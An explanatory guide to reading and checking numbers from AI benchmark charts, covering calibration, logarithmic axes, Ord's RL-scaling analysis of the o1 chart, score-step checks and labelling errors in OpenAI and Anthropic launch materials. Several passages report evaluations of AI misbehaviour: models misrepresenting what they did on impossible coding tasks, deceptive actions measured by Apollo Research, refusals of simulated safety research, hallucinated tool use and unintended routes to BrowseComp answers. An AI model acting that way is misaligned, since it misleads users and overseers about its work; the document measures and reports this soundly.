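*Unlocking Scientific Data Hidden in Charts* reports that ChartRecover, an automatic digitizing program, first used the centres of the axis labels as calibration points. The labels were slightly out of line with their tick marks, which caused large systematic errors, so the developers switched to the ticks. If the labels in the invented chart sat 3 rows above their gridlines, calibrating on the labels would make every score 0.43 points too low.

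It therefore makes sense to ask the model for its code and the pixel positions of the calibration points, a third tick and every mark. A reader can check these as they would a colleague's measurements. A table alone doesn't show whether the model measured the values or estimated them.

### Redrawing the chart over the original

Drawing the extracted values on top of the original chart is a good check for any method. It also works when a language model gives no pixel positions, because the reader can calculate where each value should be. This only requires turning the conversion formula around:

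row = y0 + (value − v0)(y1 − y0)/(v1 − v0)

On the invented chart, 20% is at row 680 and 100% is at row 120, so the row for any value is 680 − 7(value − 20). Suppose a language model reads the three bars as 60%, 78% and 43%. To check these readings, the reader draws a thin line across each bar at the calculated row and compares it with the middle of the bar's outline.

| Model | Value from the language model | Row of the drawn line | Actual row | Result |
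| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 400 | 413 | 13 rows too high |
| B | 78% | 274 | 272 | 2 rows too low |
| C | 43% | 519 | 517 | 2 rows too low |

All three answers would pass a 5% tolerance, but the line for Model A is clearly above its bar, exactly on the 60% gridline. The bar's true value is 58.1%, so the language model probably gave the nearest tick. The other two lines are off by about 0.3 points, which is consistent with rounding to whole numbers.

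He and colleagues built a program for correcting the values a language model extracts from a chart. The user calibrates the axes, the program places the model's values on the chart as movable markers, and the user drags any misplaced marker to the correct position. In their study, 12 people used it to check and correct every value in 24 real charts.

The overlay won't reveal a calibration error if the reader digitized the values and converts them back with the same calibration, because the error cancels out and the lines still land exactly on the bars. For example, a reader who took the bottom of the invented chart as 0% would get 47.7% for Model A, and converting that back would return row 413.

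A reader can catch such an error by redrawing the whole chart in plotting software, with the axis limits read again from the printed labels, and lining up the two frames. With the axis starting correctly at 20%, a bar of 47.7% would end 73 rows below the original. In a grouped chart, giving each redrawn bar its model's colour from the legend also reveals swapped models, because their bars will have the wrong height or colour.

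## Logarithmic axes and axes without numbers

Charts of cost, training compute or working time often have a logarithmic axis because the values can differ by a factor of thousands. Equal distances on such an axis represent equal ratios, so the linear conversion fails.

Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so the logarithm of the value rises evenly along the axis. The reader can therefore use the linear conversion on the logarithms. If the calibration points are at columns x0 and x1 and have the values v0 and v1, a mark at column x satisfies

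(log value − log v0)/(log v1 − log v0) = (x − x0)/(x1 − x0)

Solving for the value gives

value = v0 × (v1/v0)^((x − x0)/(x1 − x0))

Suppose a scatter plot shows several models' scores against their cost per task. The logarithmic horizontal axis runs from $1 at pixel column 100 to $10,000 at column 900, so four factors of ten cover 800 pixels, or 200 pixels each. A point at column 560 is 460/800 = 0.575 of the way along. Its cost is 10,000^0.575 = 10^2.3, or about $200.

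### Why a pixel is worth a percentage

On this axis, moving a mark one pixel to the right multiplies its value by 10^(1/200) = 1.0116, wherever the mark is. One pixel therefore changes the value by about 1.2%, which is 2 cents at $2 and $58 at $5,000.

If a factor of ten covers P pixels, an error of e pixels multiplies the value by 10^(e/P). For small errors, this changes the value by about 230 × e/P percent. The usual error bound between the calibration points is one pixel, so U on the invented axis is 1.2% of the value.

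Larger errors are lopsided. Placing a mark 20 pixels too far right gives a value 26% too high, but placing it 20 pixels too far left gives a value only 21% too low. Error bars are lopsided in the same way, so one that extends 40 pixels to each side of the $200 point runs from $126 to $317.

Small values can be read more precisely on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one, and large values less precisely. If the same 800 pixels covered $0 to $10,000 on a linear axis, each pixel would represent $12.50, which is more than the value of a $10 point but 0.25% of a $5,000 one. The two axes are equally precise at about $1,080.

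On a logarithmic axis, the ratio of two values is 10^(d/P), where d is the distance between their marks and P is the distance that represents a factor of 10. A mistake that shifts both marks equally therefore does not change the ratio.

### A logarithmic axis calibrated as linear

The reader has to set a digitizing program to a logarithmic scale when the axis is logarithmic. If the reader calibrates the invented axis on $1 and $10,000 but leaves the program on a linear scale, the program returns $5,000 for the $100 gridline at column 500, an error large enough to notice easily.

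The mistake is harder to see if the reader calibrates on neighbouring gridlines. With $100 at column 500 and $1,000 at column 700, linear interpolation gives 100 + (60/200) × 900 = $370 for the $200 point at column 560. Every value between the two gridlines comes out too high, by up to 86%, but still looks reasonable. Checking a third gridline exposes the mistake, because the same calculation gives −$800 for the $10 line.

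The reader can correct the values without measuring the chart again. The wrong value of $370 is (370 − 100)/900 = 0.3 of the way from $100 to $1,000, so the correct value on the logarithmic axis is 100 × 10^0.3 ≈ $200.

### What survives when the numbers are missing

Developers sometimes publish a chart with no numbers on one axis, usually to keep the amount of compute secret. If the axis is logarithmic, its minor ticks may still show the scale. These ticks usually mark 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9 times a power of ten, and they get closer together towards the next power. On the invented axis, the gaps are about 60, 35, 25, 19, 16, 13, 12, 10 and 9 pixels, and then the pattern repeats.

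The widest gap always begins at a power of ten, so P is the distance from the start of one widest gap to the start of the next. If less than one full pattern is visible, P can be calculated from the gap between 1 and 2, which is 30.1% of P.

Suppose someone erases the dollar amounts from the invented chart. Two points at columns 340 and 640 are 300 pixels apart, so their costs differ by a factor of 10^(300/200) = 31.6. But the reader can't tell whether the costs are $16 and $500 or $1,600 and $50,000. The same unknown multiplier applies to every cost on the chart, so knowing one cost would determine the rest.

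An error in P changes the ratio more over longer distances. If the reader measures P as 199 pixels instead of 200, the ratio comes out 1.8% too high. Measuring across all four factors of ten and dividing by four to get P reduces the effect of a one-pixel error to 0.4%.

How much an unnumbered axis reveals depends on what else the developer left in place:

| Unnumbered axis | What the reader can recover |
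| --- | --- |
| Logarithmic, with minor ticks | Ratios between values |
| Logarithmic, no minor ticks | Only how the ratios compare: twice the distance means the ratio squared |
| Linear, position of zero known | Ratios between values |
| Linear, position of zero unknown | Ratios between differences |

Comparing values on a logarithmic axis requires knowing the factor between evenly spaced ticks. Two marks 1.5 tick intervals apart differ by a factor of 31.6 if each interval is a factor of ten, but by a factor of 2.8 if each is a doubling.

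### Ord's reading of the o1 chart

The best-known unnumbered chart in AI is in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model. The model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The chart has two scatter plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult maths exam for US high-school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and gets feedback on its solutions. The other plots accuracy against inference compute, which the model uses while answering. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers.

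A straight line on such a chart means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that this makes progress look cheaper than it is. Its example is the ARC-AGI puzzles, where the high-compute version of o3 scored much higher than its predecessor, o1, but used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1's low-compute version. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 to do a task that an untrained person could do for $3.

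In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord used the o1 chart to compare scaling RL compute with scaling inference compute. He noticed that both compute axes cover almost exactly a factor of 100. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute and from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, so the RL line is about half as steep.

To see what half the slope implies, write the score in each panel as

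score = a + b × log10(compute)

Multiplying the compute by R raises the score by b × log10(R). For RL and inference to give the same gain, the two increases have to satisfy

b_RL × log10(R_RL) = b_inf × log10(R_inf)

If b_RL is half of b_inf, then log10(R_RL) is twice log10(R_inf), and doubling a logarithm squares the number. So

R_RL = R_inf²

A 100-fold increase in inference compute then has the same effect as a 10,000-fold (100²) increase in RL compute, while a tenfold increase in RL compute matches only about a threefold (√10) increase in inference compute.

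The missing numbers don't affect this result, because multiplying every compute value in a panel by an unknown constant changes a but not b. The result does depend on the span of the axis. If the RL panel covered a factor of 1,000 instead of 100, its line would gain 11 points per factor of ten, and the 10,000 would become about 285,000. Ord's paper version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes a copy of the chart with relative compute numbers on the axes, which confirm the factor of 100.

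### How precise the 10,000 is

Taken literally, Ord's scores give about a 4,300-fold increase, not 10,000-fold. The RL line gains 33 points over two factors of ten, or 16.5 points for each, so going from 20% to 80% would take 60/16.5 = 3.64 factors of ten. The RL slope is 0.55 times the inference slope, and rounding 0.55 to 0.5 more than doubles the answer.

For the same reason, small reading errors that would hardly matter for a single score have a large effect here. If the scores of 33% and 66% could each be off by 2 points, the gain is between 29 and 37 points. Because the gain affects an exponent, the required increase in RL compute ranges from 1,750-fold to 13,700-fold.

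The upper end of the inference panel is also uncertain. OpenAI quotes an accuracy of 74.4% for o1 at its highest inference setting, which is below Ord's rough figure of 80%. The chart may show different runs, but if the line ended at 74.4%, the matching increase in RL compute would be only about 2,000-fold.

The shape of the curve matters too. A score can't rise above 100%, so a straight line can fit only part of the curve, and Ord presumes that the points lie on the middle of an S-curve. On a logistic curve, a common S-curve, log(p/(1 − p)) rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, where p is the score as a fraction. This quantity changes by 1.37 between 33% and 66% (using natural logarithms) and by 2.77 between 20% and 80%. The RL increase is then about 11,000-fold, much closer to Ord's figure.

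Ord checked his estimate against a chart from the launch of o3. On another version of the AIME, OpenAI's scores rose from about 26% to 88% over four factors of ten in RL compute. The same two calculations can be made for that chart:

| Scores read by Ord | RL increase for 20% to 80%, straight line | RL increase for 20% to 80%, logistic curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 chart: 33% to 66% over a factor of 100 | 4,300 | 11,000 |
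| o3 chart: 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000 | 7,400 | 4,500 |

All four results are in the thousands or just above, so 10,000 is a fair order of magnitude but not a measurement.

### The other charts Ord used

Ord found that scores also rose from 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute on other benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, had almost exactly the same slope on another AIME benchmark, and several families of OpenAI models had roughly that slope on ARC-AGI-1. But Ord notes that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one.

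As far as Ord knows, OpenAI has not published RL training curves for other benchmarks, so he also measured horizontal distances between models. In a chart of accuracy against tokens, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. Since o3 had about ten times as much RL training, this matches the predicted factor of √10 (about 3.2). This check is useful because it uses the gap between two curves instead of the slope of one.

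The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is weaker. The chart shows that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on two benchmarks. Ord says this would fit if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL training as o3, but the factor of ten is an assumption, since he has no figure for GPT-5's training.

Ord also drew on a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4, which suggested that the company had used about as much compute on RL as on pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. This ratio is enough to calculate how much scaling up RL would increase total training compute. If each stage counts as 1 unit, the total is 2. Ten times as much RL would bring the total to 11, which is 5.5 times as much.

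Ord then goes beyond the charts, citing two earlier estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. He squares 1,000 to estimate that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL. This calculation raises any error in the slope to a higher power, and the estimate also depends on whether results from other systems apply to reasoning models.

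### Objections to Ord's conclusion

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises treating the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt" because OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes, Ord read the slopes from a few points, and outsiders don't know the details that can change a scaling trend.

The missing numbers are the least serious of these problems, since slopes don't depend on absolute values and the labelled copy confirms the span. The small number of points is a more serious limitation. The o3 chart helps, but it comes from the same company and covers the same kind of exam.

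Epoch AI's other objection, which applies even if Ord read every point perfectly, is that the slope of an RL line depends on the training algorithm. In one paper Epoch AI cites, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the result may not hold for those models. But if OpenAI doubled the slope of its RL line, RL would scale as well as inference does in the o1 chart, and the 10,000 would fall to 100. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient at first, when it was a small part of the training cost, and has probably made it more efficient since.

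Ord's explanation for the shallow slope is also open to question. He says the slope fits with how little RL learns from its compute, which he estimates is less than a ten-thousandth of the information pre-training gets from the same amount. But if RL needed a constant 10,000 times as much compute for every score, the line would move right without becoming flatter. Inefficiency can explain the slope only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

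Ord argues that RL helps mainly by letting a model make good use of longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer for Sonnet 3.7. Despite the dispute over the slope, Epoch AI accepts this, and adds that RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference compute. A comparison of slopes leaves out that benefit, because it only covers scores that both kinds of scaling can reach.

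They disagree about how long the extra inference cost will last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times per year. The o1 chart can't settle this because all its points come from one model at one moment.

### Epoch AI's reading of the o3 training chart

In an earlier newsletter, Epoch AI used the o3 training chart to ask how much further this kind of training could grow. The chart appeared in OpenAI's launch video, where the presenters gave no explanation beyond what was on the screen. On the chart, the final version of o3 is clearly a factor of ten to the right of o1. OpenAI also states in its launch post that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute.

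Neither the chart nor that phrase makes clear whether OpenAI meant the compute for the whole training process or only for the RL stage. Epoch AI concluded that it was most likely the RL stage, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25% on the AIME. A model with so little total training would probably have failed the exam almost completely. If the chart showed total compute, it would also imply that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 without finishing their pre-training.

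The size of the gap between o1 and o3 supports this. In an example of Ord's, total compute including RL training is 1.01 times the pre-training compute for o1 and 1.1 times for o3, an increase of only 9%. If a factor of ten covered 200 pixels, o1 and o3 would be about 7 pixels apart on an axis of total compute but 200 pixels apart on an axis of RL compute, a difference too large to be a plausible reading error.

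OpenAI removed this doubt for the o1 chart by describing train-time compute in the text as reinforcement learning. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a later OpenAI paper, also names RL training and test-time compute as the two quantities that improved o1's maths results. For the o3 chart, Ord's check depends on the same inference as Epoch AI's and also treats two models as points on one line. Epoch AI says better data or algorithms may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models. If they caused part of the jump from o1 to o3, compute contributed less than the line suggests.

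Even with the right label on the axis, the chart gives no absolute amount of compute. To estimate one, Epoch AI used R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with scores similar to o1's. It had estimated that R1's RL training took about 6 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). If o1 used the same amount, o3 used about 6 × 10^24.

But Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which also has impressive scores, used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for RL, about 15,000 times less than R1. Microsoft had first trained it on reasoning examples from another model, so it may be a poor guide to o1. Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 were probably closer to R1 or above it, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company counts training compute. The plausible starting points for o1 differ by far more than the known ratio of about ten between o1 and o3.

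## Checking readings against task counts and quoted figures

Developers usually print at least a few of the scores behind a chart and often state how many tasks a test had. Readers can check their measurements from the chart against both, and sometimes they find the developer's mistakes too.

### Comparing a reading with a quoted value

Suppose a reader measures a bar at r with an error bound of U, and the developer quotes the score as q. The value the developer plotted lies between r − U and r + U. If the developer rounded q in the usual way, the unrounded score lies within h of it, where h is half of the last printed digit (0.5 points for 58% and 0.05 points for 58.3%). The reading and the quoted value are compatible if

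|r − q| ≤ U + h

For Model A in the invented chart, the reading is 58.14% and U is 0.21 points. A quoted value of 58.3% would be compatible with the reading, because the difference of 0.16 points is below the limit of 0.26, but a quoted value of 58.6% would not be.

A pass doesn't prove the two numbers are the same. The test is certain to catch only discrepancies larger than 2U + 2h, which is about 0.5 points here. Whether that is precise enough depends on how close together the bars are. On CyberGym, Anthropic quotes 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are 2 points apart. If U is 0.2 points, readings with the two bars swapped would fail the test. In a blurry chart with a U of 2 points, they could pass.

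The quoted value also has to be independent of the reading. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card charts how often models refuse to help with simulated AI safety research and quotes rates of 18% for Mythos Preview and 12% for Opus 4.6. A reader can calibrate on the axis, measure these two bars and compare the results with the quoted rates. If both match, the reader has good reason to trust measurements of the chart's other bars.

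If the reader instead uses the two bars as calibration points, the formula returns exactly 18% and 12% for them even if the reader measured the wrong bars, so the match doesn't confirm the readings. The calibration would also be poor, because each quoted rate could be off by half a point, and for a bar at 30% those errors could add up to 2.5 points. Similarly, a reader who uses a printed score to work out where a bar's outline lies can't also use that score as a check.

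Some quoted claims give no figures but still limit what the chart can show. Anthropic writes that three models have "identical" honesty rates on MASK, which tests whether pressure can make a model state things it believes to be false. The tops of their bars should therefore be within a pixel of each other, or within about one percentage point if Anthropic was comparing rounded percentages.

A loosely worded claim is a weaker check on a chart reading than an exact figure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 88% on Aider polyglot, a code-editing test, and calls this a one-third reduction in errors compared to o3. That would put o3 at 82%, but the table further down the page lists 79.6%, which makes the reduction 41%. Someone who measured o3's bar at 79.6% would be right to trust that measurement over the "one-third" claim.

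### Score steps

A test with a fixed number of tasks can produce only certain scores. The score step is the smallest possible difference between two of them. If a test has n tasks, the model tries each one k times, and every attempt either passes or fails, the score step is

1/(n × k)

If graders can also give half marks, the step is half as large.

The idea comes from the GRIM ("granularity-related inconsistency of means") test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised to check averages in psychology papers. If 25 people each answer a question with a whole number, the total is a whole number and the average is a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. An average of 3.48 is possible but 3.47 is not, so a paper that reports 3.47 contains a mistake, which could be in the average or in the number of people. With 200 people the step is 0.005, so every average with two decimals is possible and the test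 can't detect mistakes.

The Mythos Preview card gives enough detail to calculate the score steps for three cyber tests:

| Test | Attempts | Score step in points | Pixels on a 500-pixel axis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, Mythos Preview | 35 × 10 = 350 | 1/350 = 0.286 | 1.4 |
| Cybench, three older models | 35 × 30 = 1,050 | 1/1,050 = 0.095 | 0.5 |
| CyberGym | 1,507 × 1 = 1,507 | 1/1,507 = 0.066 | 0.3 |
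| Firefox, full exploits only | 50 × 5 = 250 | 1/250 = 0.4 | 2 |
| Firefox, average grade with half marks | 50 × 5 = 250 | 0.5/250 = 0.2 | 1 |

The reader can use the step to turn a percentage into a number of successes. Suppose a Cybench bar reads 90.0% with a U of 0.2 points. With 350 attempts, only 315 successes would give a score in that range, but with 1,050 attempts, any number from 943 to 947 would.

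Opus 4.6's quoted CyberGym score of 0.67 could be anything from 0.665 to 0.675 before rounding. Multiplying by 1,507 tasks gives 1,002.2 to 1,017.2, so the model solved between 1,003 and 1,017 tasks, a range of 15 possible counts. A chart reading accurate to within 0.1 points would leave about three. For example, if the bar were read at 67.1%, the count would have to be 1,010, 1,011 or 1,012. The chart can therefore give a more precise result than the printed score. Identifying a single count requires U to be below half a step, or 0.033 points, which usually takes a vector graphic.

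With a vector graphic, the steps can also be used to test the calibration. If U is 0.01 points, the Cybench readings for the three older models should each be within 0.01 points of a multiple of 0.095. A wrong reading would be that close by chance about one time in five, and three independent wrong readings would all be that close about 1% of the time.

Rounding can make this check fail. If Anthropic plotted the rounded score of 0.67 for Opus 4.6, the bar would end at exactly 67.00%. The nearest possible scores with 1,507 tasks are 66.95% and 67.02%. A precise vector reading of 67.00% would therefore suggest that Anthropic rounded the score before plotting it, and the reader would again have 15 possible counts.

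### Scores that are not whole numbers of tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a real problem in a software project. OpenAI quotes 74.9% for GPT-5 and 69.1% for o3. It says it left out 23 tasks whose solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure, which leaves 477.

No whole number of tasks out of 477 gives either score. GPT-5 would score 74.8% with 357 tasks and 75.1% with 358. Going back to 500 tasks doesn't help, because every score would then be a multiple of 0.2 points, and 74.9% and 69.1% both end in an odd digit. The same page has SWE-bench scores for five other models:

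| Model | Quoted score | Equivalent tasks out of 477 | Nearest possible scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 357.3 | 74.8%, 75.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.0% | 338.7 | 70.9%, 71.1% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 329.6 | 69.0%, 69.2% |
| o4-mini | 68.1% | 324.8 | 68.1% (325 tasks) |
| GPT-5 nano | 54.7% | 260.9 | 54.7% (261 tasks) |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 260.4 | 54.5%, 54.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.6% | 112.6 | 23.5%, 23.7% |

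Only two of the seven percentages are possible with 477 tasks. About half of all one-decimal percentages are, so the two matches could easily be luck.

By contrast, all eight of OpenAI's Aider polyglot scores in the same set of tables correspond to whole numbers of the test's 225 exercises, from 14 (6.2%) to 198 (88.0%). Fewer than a quarter of one-decimal percentages are possible with 225 exercises, so the chance of all eight matching by luck is below one in 100,000. These scores appear to come from single runs.

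The SWE-bench scores are probably averages over several runs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published in the same month, reports averages over four tries per task for o3 and o4-mini on the same number of tasks. Four tries at 477 tasks make 1,908 attempts, so scores can change in steps of about 0.05 points and every score with one decimal is possible. Two tries per task would be enough to produce both headline scores, since 715 of 954 attempts is 74.9% and 659 is 69.1%.

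OpenAI's note about four tries does not cover GPT-5, so averaging is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the 74.9%. It fits what OpenAI did elsewhere on the page, where GPT-5 has 94.6% on the 2025 AIME. That exam has 30 questions, so the closest scores a single attempt could give are 93.3% and 96.7%.

The ranking of the older models o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench also differs between the two documents. O4-mini is one percentage point above o3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss card but one point below it in the post for developers. A score from one document is therefore a poor check on the other document's chart for differences of only a point or so.

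Averaging over categories can also produce a score that fails the step test. Suppose a model solves 5 of 10 tasks in one category and 30 of 40 in another, for a total of 35 of 50, or 70%. If the developer averages the two category scores instead, the result is 62.5%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 50. A score that fails the step test is a reason to look for averaging, weighting or missing tasks before suspecting an error.

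### The GPT-5 launch charts

Two slides in OpenAI's GPT-5 livestream on 7 August 2025 had bars that did not match their labels. The slides are useful test cases because the correct values later became known.

One slide showed SWE-bench results labelled 74.9% for GPT-5, 52.8% for GPT-5 without its thinking mode, 69.1% for o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o. FlowingData, a data visualisation website, pointed out that the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height and that the bar for 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%.

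A reading error could not explain this. Bars of equal height should represent equal values, to within about a pixel, but the labels on these two were 38.3 points apart. If o3's bar was drawn correctly, the bars labeled 30.8% and 52.8% were both too tall. If o3's bar was mistakenly drawn at about 30.8%, that one error explains both why it was as tall as GPT-4o's and why it was shorter than the bar labeled 52.8%.

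That points to o3, but it doesn't show whether the error was in the bar or the label. A true score of 30.8% with a mistyped label would have looked the same. Telling the two apart requires a source outside the slide. OpenAI's post for developers gives o3 a score of 69.1% in both the text and a table, which matches the label, so the error was in the bar.

The other slide was about deception. To measure "coding deception", OpenAI gives a model a programming task it cannot complete and records how often the model misrepresents what it did. The slide gave rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*.

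Here the bars were right. If o3's bar stood for 47.4% and the axis started at zero, a bar a third as tall stood for about 16%. "Roughly three times" is a crude measurement, but any ratio from 2.5 to 3.5 would put GPT-5 between 13.5% and 19.0%, far below 50%. The reader could also use the slide's second pair of bars as a check. These showed how often each model gave confident answers about images that OpenAI had removed from the questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) gives the rates as 86.7% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5, and PC Gamer found those bars in proportion.

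OpenAI later changed the 50.0% to 16.5%. The GPT-5 system card lists 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3. Two printed numbers are compatible if they differ by no more than the sum of their maximum rounding errors, each of which is half a unit in the last printed digit. By this test, 16.5% agrees with 0.17 and 47.4% agrees with 0.47, but the original 50.0% is 33 percentage points too high to agree with 0.17.

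Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave the same explanation, saying that the bars were wrong on one slide and the numbers on another. A reader who always trusted the labels would have recorded three times GPT-5's actual deception rate in this test, and one who always trusted the bars would have recorded less than half of o3's actual coding score.

When OpenAI put corrected charts on its website, it added a note that the SWE-bench scores came from 477 tasks. PC Gamer reported that some observers suspected OpenAI of dropping awkward tasks to narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5%. The 23 missing tasks are enough to change the order. GPT-5's score out of 500 would be 71.5% if it had failed all of them and 76.1% if it had solved them all. It would need to solve about 15 to match Opus 4.1.

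There is little sign that OpenAI chose the tasks to help GPT-5. The gpt-oss card calls the 477 a "fixed subset" and uses it for o3 and o4-mini as well, and the post for developers lists the 23 omitted tasks by name. Anyone with task-by-task results for another model can therefore recalculate its score on the same 477. The sampling error on a test of this size is about 2 points, so a lead of 0.4 points is very weak evidence that one model is better.

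When PC Gamer published its article, the original video was still on YouTube with the faulty slides. Even perfect measurements of the bars in a screenshot from that video could give the wrong score for o3.

### An honesty chart with the wrong label

The Mythos Preview card has a chart whose bars seem to be correct but whose label probably reverses their meaning. The chart shows results from a test in which Anthropic asks models about concepts and research that don't exist. It asks first whether each thing exists and then how people typically use it. A model counts as dishonest if it rejects the false premise the first time but accepts it the second time.

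The caption describes the chart as a "dishonesty rate". A reader pointed out online that Mythos Preview has the highest value, 80.0%, which would make it the least honest model. But in the text below the chart, Anthropic calls it the most consistent model and the most likely to push back on false premises.

The same reader noticed a similar conflict two pages later, in a pair of charts about hallucination. The tests behind them ask a model to use a tool it doesn't have or to work from a document that nobody attached. Mythos Preview has the tallest bars, which are captioned as hallucination rates, but Anthropic writes that the model had the lowest rate in both tests.

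Readers can also check the direction against Anthropic's warning that Opus 4.6's hallucination rate is unusually high because the testers picked prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate. Opus 4.6's bars should be tall if the captions are right, and short if the charts actually show the share of good answers.

The charts most likely show honest responses, with a dishonesty rate of about 20% for Mythos Preview. Otherwise, Anthropic would have described its own results backwards in two separate passages, which seems unlikely. Older cards can't settle this for the false-premise chart, because Anthropic made the questions harder and says the results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

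Checking the pixels does not catch this kind of labelling mistake, because the third tick, the overlay and a second reader would all confirm 80.0%. Comparing the order of the bars with the order described in the text reveals it in a few seconds, without any measurement. Anthropic's changelog of 8 April, published the day after the card, does not mention any of these charts, so a careful record would give the value as "80.0%, labelled dishonesty, probably honesty".

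### What changelogs reveal

A changelog can explain a mismatch outright. It also gives some idea of which errors the agreement test can find:

| Card | Correction | Would the agreement test have found it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-1 chart showed scores from the wrong test set | Yes, if the text quoted the right scores and they differed enough |
| Opus 4.6 | MMMU-Pro score changed from 70.7% to 70.6% | No, the difference is too small for most charts |
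| Opus 4.6 | "OSWorld" changed to "OSWorld-Verified" | No, the values stayed the same |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Mythos" changed to "Fable" on several figures | Only if the text gave the two models different scores |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5's best effort level on Vending-Bench changed from "max" to "high" | Yes, if the chart showed both levels |

Developers correct their descriptions as well as their charts. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed a minor error in its description of one figure's results. A reader who measured that figure correctly before the correction could have found that the measurement conflicted with the text.

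The Opus 4.6 card has the most informative entry for checking how much one question changes a score. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the model's best score on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73%. An improved detection system had found three more cases in which the model reached the answer in an unintended way, and Anthropic marked those answers as incorrect.

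The scores match whole numbers of correct answers on a 1,266-question test. A score of 83.97% is 1,063 correct answers, and 83.73% is 1,060. Anthropic also lowered the score for a multi-agent version from 86.81% to 86.57%, or from 1,099 correct answers to 1,096. The detection system had flagged 11 of that version's answers, and eight were still correct after Anthropic removed the leaks and ran those questions again, which accounts for the drop of three. Only about one in eight percentages with two decimals is possible on a test of this size, so the match is good evidence that these scores come from one attempt per question.

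The correction also left the card with a chart that mixes two ways of grading. Anthropic plots the single-agent BrowseComp score at several levels of computing effort, but it rechecked only the best-scoring setting. The other scores may still include answers that the new, stricter system would reject. A curve fitted to these points would slightly underestimate the gain at the top if the lower scores are too high by about as much as the top score was before the correction, and could misstate the gain in some other way if they aren't.

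### What to do about a mismatch

If the text quotes several scores from the chart, it helps to compare all of them with the readings before measuring again, because the pattern of the differences is often the quickest clue to what caused them.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| All readings are off by the same number of points | Misjudged outline or wrong starting value on the axis |
| The error grows steadily along the axis | Misplaced or mislabelled calibration point |
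| The reading matches another model's quoted score | Swapped series |
| The reading and the quoted value add up to 100% | Reversed metric, such as honesty and dishonesty |
| All scores differ by the same ratio, such as 477/500 | Different number of tasks |
| Only one score is off | Wrong mark, a typing error or a correction to one result |

When a reading disagrees with a quoted figure, the reader should check the calibration first, because an error there affects every bar. The reader should repeat the calibration, test it against a third tick, and keep the original reading on file. Adjusting the calibration points to match the quoted figure would mean that the figure was no longer an independent check on the reading.

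The reader should then check that the mark belongs to the right model and test condition. A grouped chart may have separate bars for different time limits or for thinking on and off, and the text may quote the value of only one.

The next check is the metric, since the same trials can produce different bars. Opus 5's Firefox trials give 52.4% for full exploits, 87.2% for at least partial progress, and an average grade of 69.8% if partial progress earns half a mark. Results also depend on the grader and the settings. OpenAI changed the grading model for one instruction-following test because the default grader often misjudged the answers. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it ran its tests of dangerous capabilities at a higher verbosity than customers can select.

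A change of definition can change a score substantially. For OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, averaged the model's rate of deceptive actions over 24 test environments. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that Apollo later adopted a stricter definition of deception for one environment, which lowered the rate there from 57% to 2.1%. If all 24 environments count equally, that change lowers the average by 54.9/24, or 2.3 points. The revised average is 2.46%, so the old definition would have given almost twice as much. A reader who compared a chart using one definition with a number using the other could mistake the difference for a calibration error.

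Finally, the chart and the quoted value should come from the same edition of the document. OpenAI, for example, added a section to the web version of its GPT-5 card in April 2026, more than eight months after publication. A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI notes that its numbers for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, differ slightly from those in an earlier post, which used an older version of the test.

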